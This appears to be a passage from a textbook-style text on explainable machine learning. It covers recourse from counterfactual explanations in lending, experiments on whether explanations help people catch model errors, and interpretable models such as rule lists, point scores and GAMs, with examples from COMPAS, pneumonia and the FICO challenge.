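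Advice has to be limited to features the person can change. *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification* (Ustun, Spangher and Liu, 2018) studies models that add up weighted features. If people can raise or lower one of the features without limit, everyone has recourse, because a large enough change outweighs everything else. But a fixed feature can leave some people with no recourse. Suppose a lender requires three points, gives one for each of three things an applicant can change, and deducts two for something the applicant can't change. Anyone with the fixed feature can get at most one point. A person who is unable to work has no recourse with the toy lender either, since nobody without a regular income scores above 500.

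Barocas and colleagues warn that if a search for the easiest change leaves out features the applicant cannot change, it could hide the fact that the decision depended mostly on race and lead her to believe that she could control the outcome.

Changing one feature can also change another. Suppose our 400-point applicant finds a job but has to buy a car on credit to get there. She now has an income and high debt, so she scores 500 and the lender refuses her again. She would have scored the predicted 800 only if her debt had stayed low. Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, object that a counterfactual tells people what has to be different but not how to achieve it, and propose looking for the smallest set of actions instead.

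Wachter and colleagues deliberately left causal effects out. If a clerk forgot to enter an applicant's income, correcting that entry changes nothing else in her file, so treating the features as independent is right for finding errors. They add that accurate causal models are hard to build and to explain. This is a good defence of using counterfactuals to check a file, but it doesn't help someone who wants to plan her next year. *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports a proof that nobody can guarantee recourse without the full causal model, though a method given only which features affect which can find advice that works with high probability.

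### Hidden assumptions

Barocas and colleagues identify four assumptions that people tend to overlook, including that a change in a feature corresponds to a clear action. Suppose a lender considers income and time in the current job. An applicant told that she needs a higher income could wait for a raise, which improves both, or move to a better-paid job, which resets her time in the job. If the explanation mentions only income, she may take the new job without knowing that the shorter time there counts against her.

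The next assumption is that we can use the training data to compare changes in different features. In one lender's data, a year in the job might be equivalent to an extra $5,000 of income, and in another's, $10,000. An applicant might be able to qualify with either $7,500 more income or one more year in her job. The first lender would name the extra year as the smaller change, because on its scale $7,500 is equivalent to a year and a half. The second would name the income, because on its scale $7,500 is equivalent to nine months, though neither scale measures how hard the changes are for her.

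Explanations also tend to ignore the rest of a person's life. Someone who plans to change jobs to get better health insurance is unlikely to stay for the sake of a credit score. Lenders could tailor their advice if they knew about applicants' health, families and plans. Barocas and colleagues warn that collecting this information would invade applicants' privacy and so reduce the autonomy the advice is meant to support. They accept that better-informed advice could still increase autonomy on balance, and think whether it does may depend on how much power the lender has and what constrains it.

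Finally, these explanations rest on the assumptions that the model is stable, that increasing a favourable feature always helps, and that the outcome is a yes or no. A model might score people with two to four years in a job higher than those with five or more, so an applicant who stays too long could end up worse off. The nearest change can point in opposite directions for two almost identical applicants, as the theorem about robust attributions showed. A borrower who wants a low interest rate learns little from hearing how to qualify for a high one.

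### When the lender updates its model

Following advice takes time, and lenders retrain their models regularly. The 500-point applicant could build a long history and reach exactly 600 points, but a lender that had raised its threshold to 610 in the meantime would refuse her. If she lowered her debt instead, she would be 190 points above the new threshold.

Even retraining a model on the same data can make counterfactual advice fail. König and colleagues compared recommendations on four synthetic or partly synthetic datasets. Following ordinary counterfactuals was unlikely to lead to acceptance by other models with similar accuracy. The same was true of advice that took account of causal effects between features but aimed only at acceptance.

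Researchers have responded with *robust* recourse, which recommends changes that most plausible future models would accept. In *Beyond Robust Algorithmic Recourse*, Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi (2026) tested three such methods in 7,020 simulated runs on 39 datasets. In each run, they trained a model on half the data, assumed everyone it rejected followed the advice exactly, and checked the result against new models trained on the other half.

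Advice that survived more often tended to send people to regions of the data where favourable outcomes dominate. Ganesh and colleagues argue that these regions mostly reflect the majority's behaviour. On most datasets with demographic information, more durable advice also came with a larger *social burden*, the gap between groups in a measure that combines how often the model rejects their members with how far those rejected members have to move. These are correlations across settings, but they fit a theorem in the same work that greater robustness requires moving towards regions where favourable outcomes dominate. Some methods kept recommending larger changes after the advice had become as durable as it could get.

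Ganesh and colleagues would rather put part of the burden on the lender. Several models often predict about equally well, so the lender could train a few and deploy the one under which the most past advice still works. If half of all suitable models would accept an applicant, the chance that at least one of three random ones does is 1 − 0.5³, or 87.5%. But the lender has to use one model for everyone, and a model that accepts her may reject someone else who followed the advice. In the simulations, choosing among 10 or 100 models helped, mainly when the advice had worked about half the time before, but some advice sometimes still failed.

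According to Barocas and colleagues, Wachter and colleagues made a simpler suggestion, that the law should treat a counterfactual as a promise. A lender would then have to approve anyone who made the recommended change, whatever its current model predicted. This protects the applicant best, but whether a lender can afford it depends on whether people who follow the advice repay their loans.

### A better score or a better borrower

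Suppose the toy lender recognises a regular income by monthly deposits. A friend could send our applicant the same sum every month, and she would score 800 without being any more able to repay. König and colleagues call this acceptance without improvement. Their example is a model that screens hospital visitors for Covid by their symptoms. An infected visitor who took cough drops would change the model's prediction but would still be infected.

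In König and colleagues' simulations, ordinary counterfactuals and acceptance-focused causal advice produced improvement rates close to zero wherever this kind of gaming was possible and took little effort. For example, applicants for a programming job were told only to polish their profiles on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The researchers' own method considers only actions that affect the real outcome, such as getting a degree. It led to both improvement and acceptance, and the acceptance held under new models, but following the advice took more effort. The method also requires causal knowledge that lenders rarely have, and the simulations assumed that this knowledge was correct.

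Advice can also stop working when many applicants follow it. If they polish their profiles, a good profile is no longer a sign of skill, and the next model will give it less weight. König, Fokkema and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations*, simulated this with a causal model fitted to college admission data. After they retrained the admission model on data that included people who had followed the advice, those people's acceptance rate fell by nearly 80%, both for ordinary counterfactuals and for causal advice aimed at acceptance. They had set the effort each change required so that changing a mere sign of ability was the more attractive option, so the figure illustrates a severe case, not how common the problem is.

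The problem can arise even when people make an honest effort. In another of their examples, 55% of people with a degree are qualified for a job. The model rejects people who have neither a degree nor any activity on GitHub, and these people tend to lack autonomy, which the data doesn't record. If they all get degrees, only 18% of them become qualified. Once they make up a fifth of the data, the share of qualified people among those with a degree and a GitHub record falls to about 43%, and a model with a 50% threshold rejects the whole group. *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse* (2026) models advice and retraining together, and presents algorithms that provably converge.

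*The Risks of Recourse in Binary Classification* (Fokkema, Garreau and van Erven, 2023) examines how recourse affects a lender's error rate. The smallest change that wins approval usually moves an applicant only to the threshold, where the model is least certain. If a lender refuses an applicant with a 10% chance of repaying, the decision has a 10% chance of being wrong. Suppose she follows the advice and the lender approves her. If her chance of repaying has truly risen to 50%, the approval has a 50% chance of being wrong. If only her data improved and her chance of repaying is still 10%, the approval has a 90% chance of being wrong. Fokkema and colleagues prove that, under fairly general conditions, recourse always raises the error rate of an optimal classifier, and it did so in a large majority of their experiments.

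They conclude that recourse is not reliably beneficial. That seems too strong for the applicant who really improved, because an error rate treats a justified refusal and a repaid loan as equally good. Still, half of the people in her position would default, which can leave them worse off than if they had been refused. A lender could reduce this risk by recommending changes that go well past the threshold, but it would then be asking more of everyone.

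None of these experiments followed real applicants. They show how advice can fail, but not how often people who receive it succeed.

### What a counterfactual is faithful to

A counterfactual gives the model's output for the applicant's own data and for one changed version of it. Anyone who can run the model can check both outputs, so a counterfactual is much easier to test than an attribution. If the lender also claims that no smaller change would have changed the decision, it has to check the smaller changes too.

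The two points reveal little about the rest of the model. "With a regular income, you would have got the loan" is true of the toy lender, but it would also be true of a lender that considers only income. Our applicant can't tell from it that she should keep her debt low, or that her short credit history lowered her score. To act on it, she would also need to know which entries must stay the same and how long the lender will honour the offer.

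## Do explanations help the people who receive them?

An explanation can describe a model accurately and still not help the person who reads it. A loan officer who has the toy lender's whole formula can predict the score of any application exactly, but she can't tell from the formula that a clerk left an applicant's income off the file. An explanation might help people predict a model, notice its mistakes, make better decisions with it, trust it to the right degree, or contest its decisions. In experiments, people have often improved on one of these without improving on the others.

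### Predicting a model and catching its mistakes

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments with 3,800 online workers. The participants estimated the prices of apartments in one New York neighbourhood, most with help from a model that adds up weighted features. Everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment. Some had a model that used only the number of bathrooms and the floor area, and others had one that used all eight. Within each group, some could see the model's weights and the rest had a black box. The researchers chose apartments on which the two models agreed, with one exception, so differences in the participants' behaviour should come from how the model was presented.

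In the first experiment, 998 people guessed what price a model would predict for an apartment, saw its prediction, and then gave their own estimate. Another 252 estimated the prices without a model. Those who could see the weights of the two-feature model were the best at guessing their model's predictions. But on ordinary apartments they followed it no more closely than other people followed the eight-feature black box, even though they said they were more confident in it, by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. Following the model more closely would have made their estimates more accurate, because the model alone did better than the people who adjusted its predictions.

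The last apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model adds $350,000 for each bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms, so its price was much too high. Participants who were shown the model's weights could see the cause of the mistake, yet they corrected it less than participants with a black-box model did. A second experiment, with 598 new participants and prices a tenth as high, had the same result.

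Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that the extra numbers distracted people from the odd apartment. In their third experiment, participants wrote down their own estimates before seeing any model, and those who could see the weights then corrected the model's mistake about as well as everyone else. In the fourth, participants again saw the model first, and those who could see the weights again corrected the mistake less well than the others. The difference disappeared among people who read a warning that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms.

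The participants were lay people paid a flat fee, so they earned nothing extra by checking carefully. The researchers had found the model's weakness by reading its weights, so they knew what kind of apartment to invent. Visible weights therefore seem more useful to someone looking for faults than to someone who is estimating a price and not expecting any.

### What data scientists make of the plots

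In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) watched 11 data scientists, whose job includes looking for faults, work with a model that predicts from US census data whether a person earns more than $50,000. Six used a generalised additive model and its curves, and five used SHAP plots of a tree ensemble. The researchers had built six common problems into the exercise. For example, they replaced the ages of 10% of the high earners with 38, the average age, which made being 38 appear to raise income sharply.

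Only 4 of the 11 participants noticed anything odd about age. One of the others saw the spike at age 38 and said "the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense". On average, participants found 2.5 of the 6 problems, although they rated their understanding of the plots at 5.6 out of 7. The plot correctly showed that the altered data had caused the model to treat 38-year-olds differently, but some participants mistook this fault for a real finding about income.

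Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with experience of machine learning. When asked what the score axis on a plot of a single decision meant, 5.6% described it accurately and more than half did not understand it at all. Many thought the scores were the model's predictions. People given the additive model answered more factual questions about their plots correctly than people given SHAP, and reported less mental effort. This is some evidence for interpretable models, but the two groups looked at different models of similar accuracy, and reading a plot correctly is easier than finding a fault with it.

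About half of those surveyed saw doctored plots, in which the researchers had rearranged the feature names so that the least important appeared to be the most important. These participants were less confident that the model was reasonable, and those using the additive model were more sceptical than those using SHAP. But they rated the model about as ready for use as participants who saw genuine plots did. Across the whole survey, only 18% rated its readiness as low. More experienced participants read the plots more accurately and were less willing to deploy the model, so training may help.

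### Deciding better with an explanation

Several earlier studies reported that people make more accurate decisions when an AI system explains its advice. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) point out in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that in eight of these studies, the AI would have done better alone. In one, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 51% of the time unaided and 75% with an AI's help, but the AI by itself was right 87% of the time. In a setting like this, an explanation can raise accuracy just by persuading people to agree with the AI more often, even if it doesn't help them recognize when the AI is wrong.

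To remove this advantage, Bansal and colleagues chose questions on which the AI was about as accurate as people. They recruited 1,626 online workers, paid them for correct answers, and gave each of them one of three tasks: judging whether beer reviews were positive, doing the same for book reviews, or answering logic questions from a law school admission test. Some participants saw only the AI's answer and its confidence (its estimated chance of being right). Others also saw an explanation. For the reviews, this was usually a set of words picked out by LIME, and for the logic questions, it was a short written argument.

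| Beer reviews | Share correct |
|---|---|
| People alone | 82% |
| AI alone | 84% |
| People who saw the AI's answer and confidence | 89% |
| People who also saw an explanation of the answer | 88% |

People and AI together did better than either alone, but explanations didn't improve the result further. The results for the other two tasks were similar. For beer reviews and logic questions, explanations of the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. The AI was correct on 42 of the 50 beer reviews and wrong on 8, so accepting its correct answers one percentage point more often offsets accepting its wrong answers about five points more often. Total accuracy can therefore stay the same while people become much worse at catching the AI's errors.

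Book reviews were a partial exception, because there the same kind of explanation made people about 5% more accurate when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most of the AI's errors on that task were obvious to people, who learned to discount the AI. Explanations by a human expert, combined with an argument for the other answer whenever the AI was unsure, did not significantly improve accuracy either. Participants still liked them. For beer reviews, 70% of people who saw these explanations said the AI's assistance had helped, compared with 57% of those who saw only its confidence.

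Explanations may not help doctors much. The literature review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% unaided, 87.7% with an AI's prediction, and 88.5% with both the prediction and a heat map, but the gain from adding the heat map was not statistically significant. In another study in the review, 97 clinicians rated heat maps as understandable and trustworthy, but a survey can't show whether heat maps would improve their diagnoses.

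*Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports a benefit, but the researchers used only cases in which the advice was correct. Anything that made people agree with the advice more often would therefore have counted as an improvement, so the result is weak evidence of how the explanations would perform with a real system that is sometimes wrong.

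Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people with an AI performed 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone. Whether the AI explained its output made no significant difference to either comparison. The experiments varied a great deal, so explanations could still help in some settings and harm in others.

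A newer analysis suggests the opposite. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) had AI agents find and code 420 papers on people working with generative AI, which produces text or images. The gain from working with AI rather than alone was larger in experiments where the AI gave an explanation than in those where it did not (p = 0.002). Vaccaro and colleagues call this finding exploratory because the two groups of experiments may also differ in their tasks or AI systems. The agents may also have made coding errors, and humans checked only 30 papers at each stage.

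The two analyses may be about different kinds of explanation. When a chatbot explains an answer, it can teach the user something about the subject, which a list of importance scores doesn't do. The experiment by Bansal and colleagues is better evidence on whether LIME's highlighted words improve decisions, because they assigned people at random to see the explanation or not.

### When checking is cheap

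In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) offer a reason for the disappointing results. People weigh the effort of checking an AI's answer against what they gain by checking. If checking the explanation takes as much work as doing the task, many will accept the answer unchecked. On this account, an explanation should help when the task is hard and the explanation is easy to check.

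In five studies, 731 people had to work out which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Some participants saw only the suggestion, and others also saw the AI's path highlighted on the maze. When the suggestion was wrong, the path went through a wall. The researchers measured *overreliance*, the share of wrong suggestions that people accepted.

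The highlighted path made no clear difference in small and medium mazes. In large ones, with 50 squares to a side, it reduced overreliance and, in an additional analysis, made people more accurate. Other participants got the path as a list of directions, such as "left, up, right", and accepted as many wrong suggestions as people with no explanation. The list gave the same path as the highlighting, but following it through the maze took far more work.

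In a study with 114 people, overreliance also fell when a correct answer earned 50 cents instead of one cent. So inability to think advice through isn't the only reason people accept it when it's wrong. The flat fee in the apartment experiments may have made participants look less capable than they were.

In an exploratory study, the part of the path beyond the wall turned blue, and none of the 15 people who saw this accepted a wrong suggestion. The result shows that people will reject an answer they can see is wrong. But the study is a poor model for real systems, because software that could recognise the illegal part of its path could also have refused to suggest that exit.

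The mazes differ from a loan decision in a more basic way, because an explanation of a maze can show whether the answer is right. A highlighted path proves that the exit is right, and a path through a wall proves that something is wrong with the answer. Importance scores can't show whether a refusal was right, because even a complete and faithful account of how the model scored an applicant doesn't show whether the applicant would have repaid, and a loan officer has no way to check that on the day of the decision.

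She can check the input. If the explanation states that the file shows no regular income, she can look at the applicant's bank statements in a minute or two. A list of seventeen signed scores gives her no such starting point. The maze results therefore support short explanations that name the recorded facts, and suggest that such explanations will help more with errors in the data than with errors in the prediction. The warning about bathrooms probably worked for a similar reason, since it directed people to something they could judge for themselves.

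Turning importance scores into prose doesn't necessarily make them easier to check. In the maze studies, a written explanation didn't reduce overreliance. For the logic questions, Bansal and colleagues wrote an argument for every option, and people who read an argument for the AI's wrong answer did worse. Neither experiment used text that a language model had written from Shapley values. But the loan explanation described earlier, in which a language model got the direction of three features wrong, also gave fluent reasons that readers had no quick way to test.

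### People on the receiving end

Most of these participants, like the loan officer, had to make their own judgement with advice from a machine. *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals' comprehension* comes closer to the position of the person affected, because it examined how people without medical training understood radiology reports with an AI's help. On some tasks, the AI was wrong and people working alone tended to be wrong too, but when people saw the explanation for the AI's wrong prediction, their judgement shifted to the correct answer. So an explanation can also lead people to reconsider, even when the AI's advice is wrong.

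People rate counterfactual explanations highly. The review of medical imaging describes a trial that randomly assigned 118 non-experts to a counterfactual explanation, LIME or a third method. The counterfactuals scored highest for understanding, trust and satisfaction. However, the researchers measured these mainly with questionnaires. The bail experts who trusted a classifier because its explanation left out race would also have given high ratings.

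Unlike someone using a model to help answer a question, a refused applicant wants to correct, contest or reverse a decision. None of the experiments above measured whether an explanation helps anyone do this. The two pooled analyses can't show this either, because they compare how well people perform a task with and without an AI.

If explanations affect applicants as they affected the people judging beer reviews, a reasonable-sounding notice would make them more willing to accept a refusal, whether or not it was correct. This would benefit a lender that wants fewer complaints but harm an applicant whose income a clerk forgot to enter. But she knows her own income better than anyone at the bank does, so if the notice mentions it, she can check it with almost no effort. By the reasoning of Vasconcelos and colleagues, she should then be fairly good at catching that kind of error.

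Researchers could use invented applications to test whether a refusal notice helps people find errors. They could plant a recording error in some of the files, give people a file with its refusal notice, and count how many find the error. They would also need to count how many people object to correct refusals, because a notice that merely made people more suspicious would also lead them to find more errors.

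## When can a simpler model replace a complex one?

A lender whose staff can read its model doesn't need LIME, SHAP or any other separate method to explain why it refused a loan. Rudin argues that lenders, courts and hospitals should use readable models for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining black boxes, partly because of an argument about explanations and partly because, she claims, readable models usually predict just as well.

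### Testing the argument

The argument against post-hoc explanation is that the explanation either matches the black box on every input, which makes the black box unnecessary, or is sometimes wrong.

Suppose we replace the toy lender's formula with a rule that gives each applicant 2 points for a regular income, 1 for low debt and 1 for a long credit history, and approves anyone with 3 or more. The rule makes the same decision as the formula for all eight kinds of applicant, so it is enough for a lender that only needs a yes or no. A lender that also uses the formula's score to set interest rates still needs the formula, because applicants who score 600 and 800 both get 3 points.

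A short list of rules, read from the top, works just as well:

1. Refuse anyone without a regular income.
2. Approve anyone else who has low debt.
3. Approve anyone else who has a long credit history.
4. Refuse everyone else.

The two versions give different reasons for refusing our applicant with 400 points. In the point version, she has only 1 of the 3 points she needs, partly because her credit history is short. In the list, the first rule decides her case, so her credit history isn't checked. Both versions reproduce every decision of the original formula, so this agreement doesn't show which reasons the formula used. Rudin objected to ProPublica's model of COMPAS on similar grounds. The first half of the dilemma still holds, because a lender that found either version could adopt it, and that version's reasons would then be the real ones.

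The dilemma also assumes Rudin's definition of an explanation as a model that itself produces decisions. That definition fits LIME's linear models and ProPublica's model of COMPAS, but not counterfactuals. "With a regular income, you would have got the loan" is exactly true of our applicant, but a lender couldn't use it to decide other applications. It does leave out a lot, so Rudin's separate complaint, that explanations often omit too much to make sense of the black box, applies better.

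An applicant can't tell whether her explanation is wrong, but the lender can run both the simple and the complex model on her application and withhold the explanation if they disagree. This check would miss an explanation that gives the same decision as the complex model but relies on the wrong features, which seems the more serious danger.

The dilemma gives good reason to distrust stand-in models, but whether a lender should give up its black box depends on what it would lose by switching. Rudin wrote that she had worked on many problems in healthcare, criminal justice, energy and finance, and had not yet found a high-stakes decision that required a complete black box.

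### Point scores

A point score adds up a few whole numbers. A 1928 score for predicting parole violations gave people points for being a "ne'er do well" or a "recent immigrant", and doctors have developed hundreds of scores for their patients. We can explain one case by listing the items that applied and the points for each. This list looks like a feature attribution, but it is the model's actual calculation.

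People used to choose the points by hand. RiskSLIM, an algorithm that Rudin helped develop, finds them from data by minimising

(1/n) Σᵢ log(1 + exp(−yᵢ Σⱼ bⱼxᵢⱼ)) + λ × (number of non-zero bⱼ)

Here xᵢⱼ is the value of feature j for person i, bⱼ is the number of points for that feature, and yᵢ is +1 if the predicted event happened to person i and −1 if it didn't. The first part is large when the score strongly favors the wrong outcome. The second part adds λ for every feature on the list, so a feature stays only if it lowers the first part by at least λ. Each bⱼ must be a whole number from −10 to 10.

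Requiring whole numbers makes the problem hard, because an algorithm can't approach the answer through small adjustments. Fitting an ordinary model and rounding its weights is easier but tends to lose accuracy. According to Rudin, newer algorithms can find the best or nearly the best points within minutes for a moderate number of features. One result is a five-item score for predicting arrest within three years of release, where each item adds or subtracts one point.

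### Rule lists and sparse trees

A rule list is a series of if-then statements, and the first one that applies decides the case. Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, present an algorithm called CORELS that finds such lists. One of its lists predicts whether someone will be arrested again within two years:

1. If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict arrest.
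2. Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

For a 40-year-old with five prior offences, the third rule applies, so the explanation is "more than three prior offences". For a 40-year-old with no prior offences, the explanation is that none of the first three rules applies.

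CORELS minimises the share of wrong predictions in the training data plus λ times the number of rules. Angelino and colleagues set λ to 0.005 for this problem, so an extra rule has to reduce the error rate by at least half a percentage point. There are far too many possible lists to try them all, so the algorithm keeps the best complete list it has found and calculates the lowest total that each unfinished list could reach if completed. If that total is no better than the current best, the algorithm drops the unfinished list and every list that extends it. When no unfinished lists remain, it has proved that no better list exists.

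The proof is useful because older methods add one condition at a time and never revise earlier choices. When such a method predicts badly, nobody can tell whether the model's form is too simple or the search missed a better model. But the proof covers only the training data and the conditions that the developers supplied, so a different set of age groups might give a better list.

A decision tree works similarly, except that each answer leads to its own next question. The explanation is the path from the first question to the outcome. A tree is *sparse* if it has few branches. Rudin notes that even a large model can give short explanations if it consists of many separate grounds for refusal, such as "at least four bad past trades" or "short credit history and at least one bad past trade". Any one ground that applies is enough to explain the refusal, but the lender should list them all, because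 an applicant who fixes only one may be refused again, like the family whose assets and home each barred them from public housing.

### Generalised additive models

Points and rules handle a feature such as income crudely, by cutting it into a few ranges. A generalised additive model, or GAM, draws a curve for it:

g(E[y]) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ)

E[y] is the expected outcome, such as the probability of default, β₀ is a starting value, and each fⱼ is the curve for one feature. The function g converts the expected outcome to a scale on which the features' contributions add up, usually the logarithm of the odds for yes/no outcomes. To explain one decision, we read each feature's contribution from its curve at the applicant's value. These contributions and the starting value add up exactly to her score.

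Classical GAMs fit a smooth curve called a spline to each feature. The explainable boosting machine (EBM) builds each curve from many small decision trees, cycling through the features one at a time. Other GAMs train a small neural network for each feature.

An additive model can't express a combination such as the toy lender's 200 extra points for having both an income and low debt. The closest one is 250 + 300A + 200B + 100C, which is off by 50 points for every kind of applicant but still makes all eight decisions correctly. For cases where this isn't good enough, a GA²M adds terms for pairs of features:

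g(E[y]) = β₀ + Σⱼ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σᵢ<ⱼ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

We can plot each pairwise term as a coloured map with one feature on each axis. The toy lender's formula is already a model of this kind, with 200AB as its only pairwise term.

### A rule list against COMPAS

Angelino and colleagues tested CORELS on the records from Broward County, Florida, that ProPublica had used to study COMPAS. They divided the records into ten parts, trained on nine and tested on the tenth, and repeated this for each part. On average, the rule lists were correct for 66.5% of people and COMPAS for 66.0%, counting a medium or high COMPAS score as a prediction of rearrest. Each result varied by almost two percentage points from part to part, so the half-point difference means very little.

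This comparison shows less about complexity than people often assume. Experts designed COMPAS by hand, and Rudin thinks it would count as an interpretable model if its owner published it. The rule lists also had the advantage of being trained on data about people in the same county. Better evidence from the same experiment is that random forests and other standard machine-learning methods did not do significantly better than the rule lists either. Angelino and colleagues ran most of those methods with default settings, so careful tuning might have improved the results a little.

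All of these models were wrong about roughly one person in three. Their similar accuracy may mean that rearrest is hard to predict from such records with any model. On a second problem, predicting which people stopped by the New York police were carrying a weapon, three of the methods that looked more accurate found more weapons than the rule list but also raised more false alarms. Choosing between models described as comparably accurate can therefore mean choosing between more missed weapons and more false alarms.

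The short rule list helps a judge even if it predicts no better than COMPAS. According to Rudin, COMPAS doesn't consider how serious the current offence is, and many judges may not know this. With the rule list, they could see at once that seriousness is left out and take it into account themselves. Fewer inputs also leave less room for clerical errors. Rudin gives the example of Glenn Rodriguez, who was denied parole because of a miscalculated COMPAS score. If people mistype 1% of entries, only about 3% of forms with three entries will contain an error, compared with more than half of COMPAS forms. People still make mistakes with simple, public scores. Angelino and colleagues mention a fully transparent score with nine factors that people had miscalculated in serious criminal cases.

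### The pneumonia model and asthma

In the 1990s, researchers trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could treat low-risk patients at home (Caruana et al., 2015, *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*). The neural network had an AUC of 0.86, meaning that 86% of the time it gave a random patient who died a higher risk score than a random survivor. Logistic regression, which uses a weighted sum, reached only 0.77.

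But a rule-based model trained on the same data had learned that asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia. Because doctors know that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, hospitals had sent patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where the treatment was so effective that they died less often than other patients. The pattern was real, but a hospital that relied on it to send these patients home would have taken away the care that produced it. The neural network had probably learned the same pattern, and perhaps others that nobody had noticed. The researchers judged the network too risky and chose logistic regression, although it was considerably less accurate.

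Caruana and colleagues later fitted a GA²M to pneumonia data and found it about as accurate as tree ensembles. It had also learned that asthma lowers the risk, but doctors could now see this in the plot and correct it by deleting or redrawing the asthma term, without changing the rest of the model. Leaving asthma out before training would have been less safe, because the model could then have learned the same pattern from a related feature.

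We could have found this fault in the neural network by changing whether some patients were recorded as having asthma and rerunning it, but only if we had thought to test asthma. A GAM shows the effect of every feature, including those nobody suspects. Someone still has to recognise the fault, which was easy here because doctors already knew the truth about asthma. Data scientists looking at the same kind of plot missed a fault when they accepted a spike in income at age 38.

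### The FICO credit challenge

In 2018 FICO, a US credit-scoring company, held a competition in explainable machine learning. It told entrants to train a black box to predict credit default and then explain it. Rudin and her colleagues instead submitted an additive model that needed no separate explanation, and it won the FICO Recognition Prize. Rudin reports that interpretable models and black boxes performed equally well on the data.

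*Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) presents an even simpler model for the same data, a single decision tree. The tree is right about 72% of the time on both the training and the test cases, which suggests that it did not just memorise the training cases. Its accuracy is comparable to that of the best neural networks and boosted trees (ensembles in which each new tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones).

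This is closer to a real lending decision than the other two examples, and here the competing models really were complex. But Rudin has a stake in the result, because she helped build both the winning model and CORELS. Models described as "comparable" can also differ in ways that matter to a lender. If a black box were half a percentage point more accurate, it would make 1,000 fewer mistakes on 200,000 applications.

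### Why accurate simple models may be common

Rudin offers a theoretical reason to expect results like these. For a given dataset, the *Rashomon set* contains every model whose error is within a small margin of the best model's. Rudin argues that if this set is large and varied, it probably contains at least one model that people can read.

Noise in the outcomes makes the set larger. Suppose that among the toy lender's applicants with a regular income, a long history and high debt, exactly half would repay. The lender approves all of them. A simpler rule that ignores credit history and approves only people with a regular income and low debt would refuse them. Each policy is right for half of this group, and the two agree about everyone else, so the simpler rule is just as accurate. If nearly all of the group repaid, the simpler rule would be less accurate.

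*On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019) tries to prove that such models exist before anyone searches for them. The core of the argument is geometric:

1. Treat each model as a point, and put two models close together if they give similar outputs.
2. Assume that within a distance δ of every complex model there is a simple one.
3. Find a ball of radius δ that lies entirely inside the Rashomon set. Every model in it is accurate, and by the assumption one of them is simple.
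4. The larger the Rashomon set, the more separate balls fit inside it, and each contributes a simple and accurate model.

The argument depends heavily on the assumption in its second step. If accurate prediction requires an intricate combination of features that no simple model can approximate, even a large Rashomon set won't contain a simple model. *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025) states this assumption, along with the need for enough noise, and treats problems with little noise separately. Very different algorithms often perform about equally well on the same data, which leads Rudin to suspect that the set is often large. A developer can look for the same pattern as a hint that the set is large.

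A large Rashomon set also means that some decisions depend on which model the lender chose. In the example above, an applicant with an income, a long history and high debt gets the loan under one model but not the other, although the two are equally accurate. Rudin welcomes the freedom to choose among such models because experts can pick the one that makes the most sense to them. She acknowledges that not everyone in the field agrees, and cites Murdoch, Singh and colleagues (2019), *Interpretable machine learning*. Developers can use this freedom to remove a foolish or unfair rule, but a lender could also use it to choose the model whose reasons would attract the fewest complaints.

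### How large is the accuracy gap now?

In *Challenging the performance-interpretability trade-off*, Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2025) compared seven kinds of GAM with seven common models, including random forests, boosted trees and neural networks. They used twenty datasets of tabular data, the rows and columns that lenders use. After 68,500 runs, they concluded that there is "no strict trade-off" between accuracy and interpretability. This means that a readable model does not always predict worse, but a particular lender could still lose accuracy by switching to one.

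The stronger black boxes have also improved. *TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025) introduced a public leaderboard of the same name for tabular data, starting with 16 models and 51 datasets chosen by hand from 1,053. Its maintainers keep adding new models. At launch, CatBoost, a boosted-tree method, came first with ordinary tuning. When the researchers combined several tuned versions of each model, the top four were two neural networks and two boosted-tree methods. The EBM was also tested but did not reach the top four.

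On the 33 smaller datasets, with up to 10,000 training rows, TabPFNv2 beat the other models by a large margin. It is a *tabular foundation model*, a neural network trained in advance on many other tables. It takes the lender's past records as input and predicts new cases without further training. By 2026 the leaderboard also included newer models such as TabPFN-2.6 and TabICLv2, according to *Explaining Tabular Foundation Model Differences Through Meta-Features* (2026), so the top of the 2025 ranking is probably out of date. Rudin once objected to comparing a 1984 decision-tree method with a 2018 neural network. Defending a modern GAM by comparing it only with boosted trees from 2018 would be just as unfair.

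The leaderboard ranks models by how often they beat one another, using the Elo rating system from chess, so it doesn't show how much accuracy a lender would lose by choosing a simpler model. A 400-point lead means winning about ten out of eleven comparisons, whether by a tenth of a percentage point or by ten points. Erickson and colleagues also restricted the benchmark to data where past and future cases come from the same population. Lenders can't count on that, since the economy and the pool of loan applicants both change.

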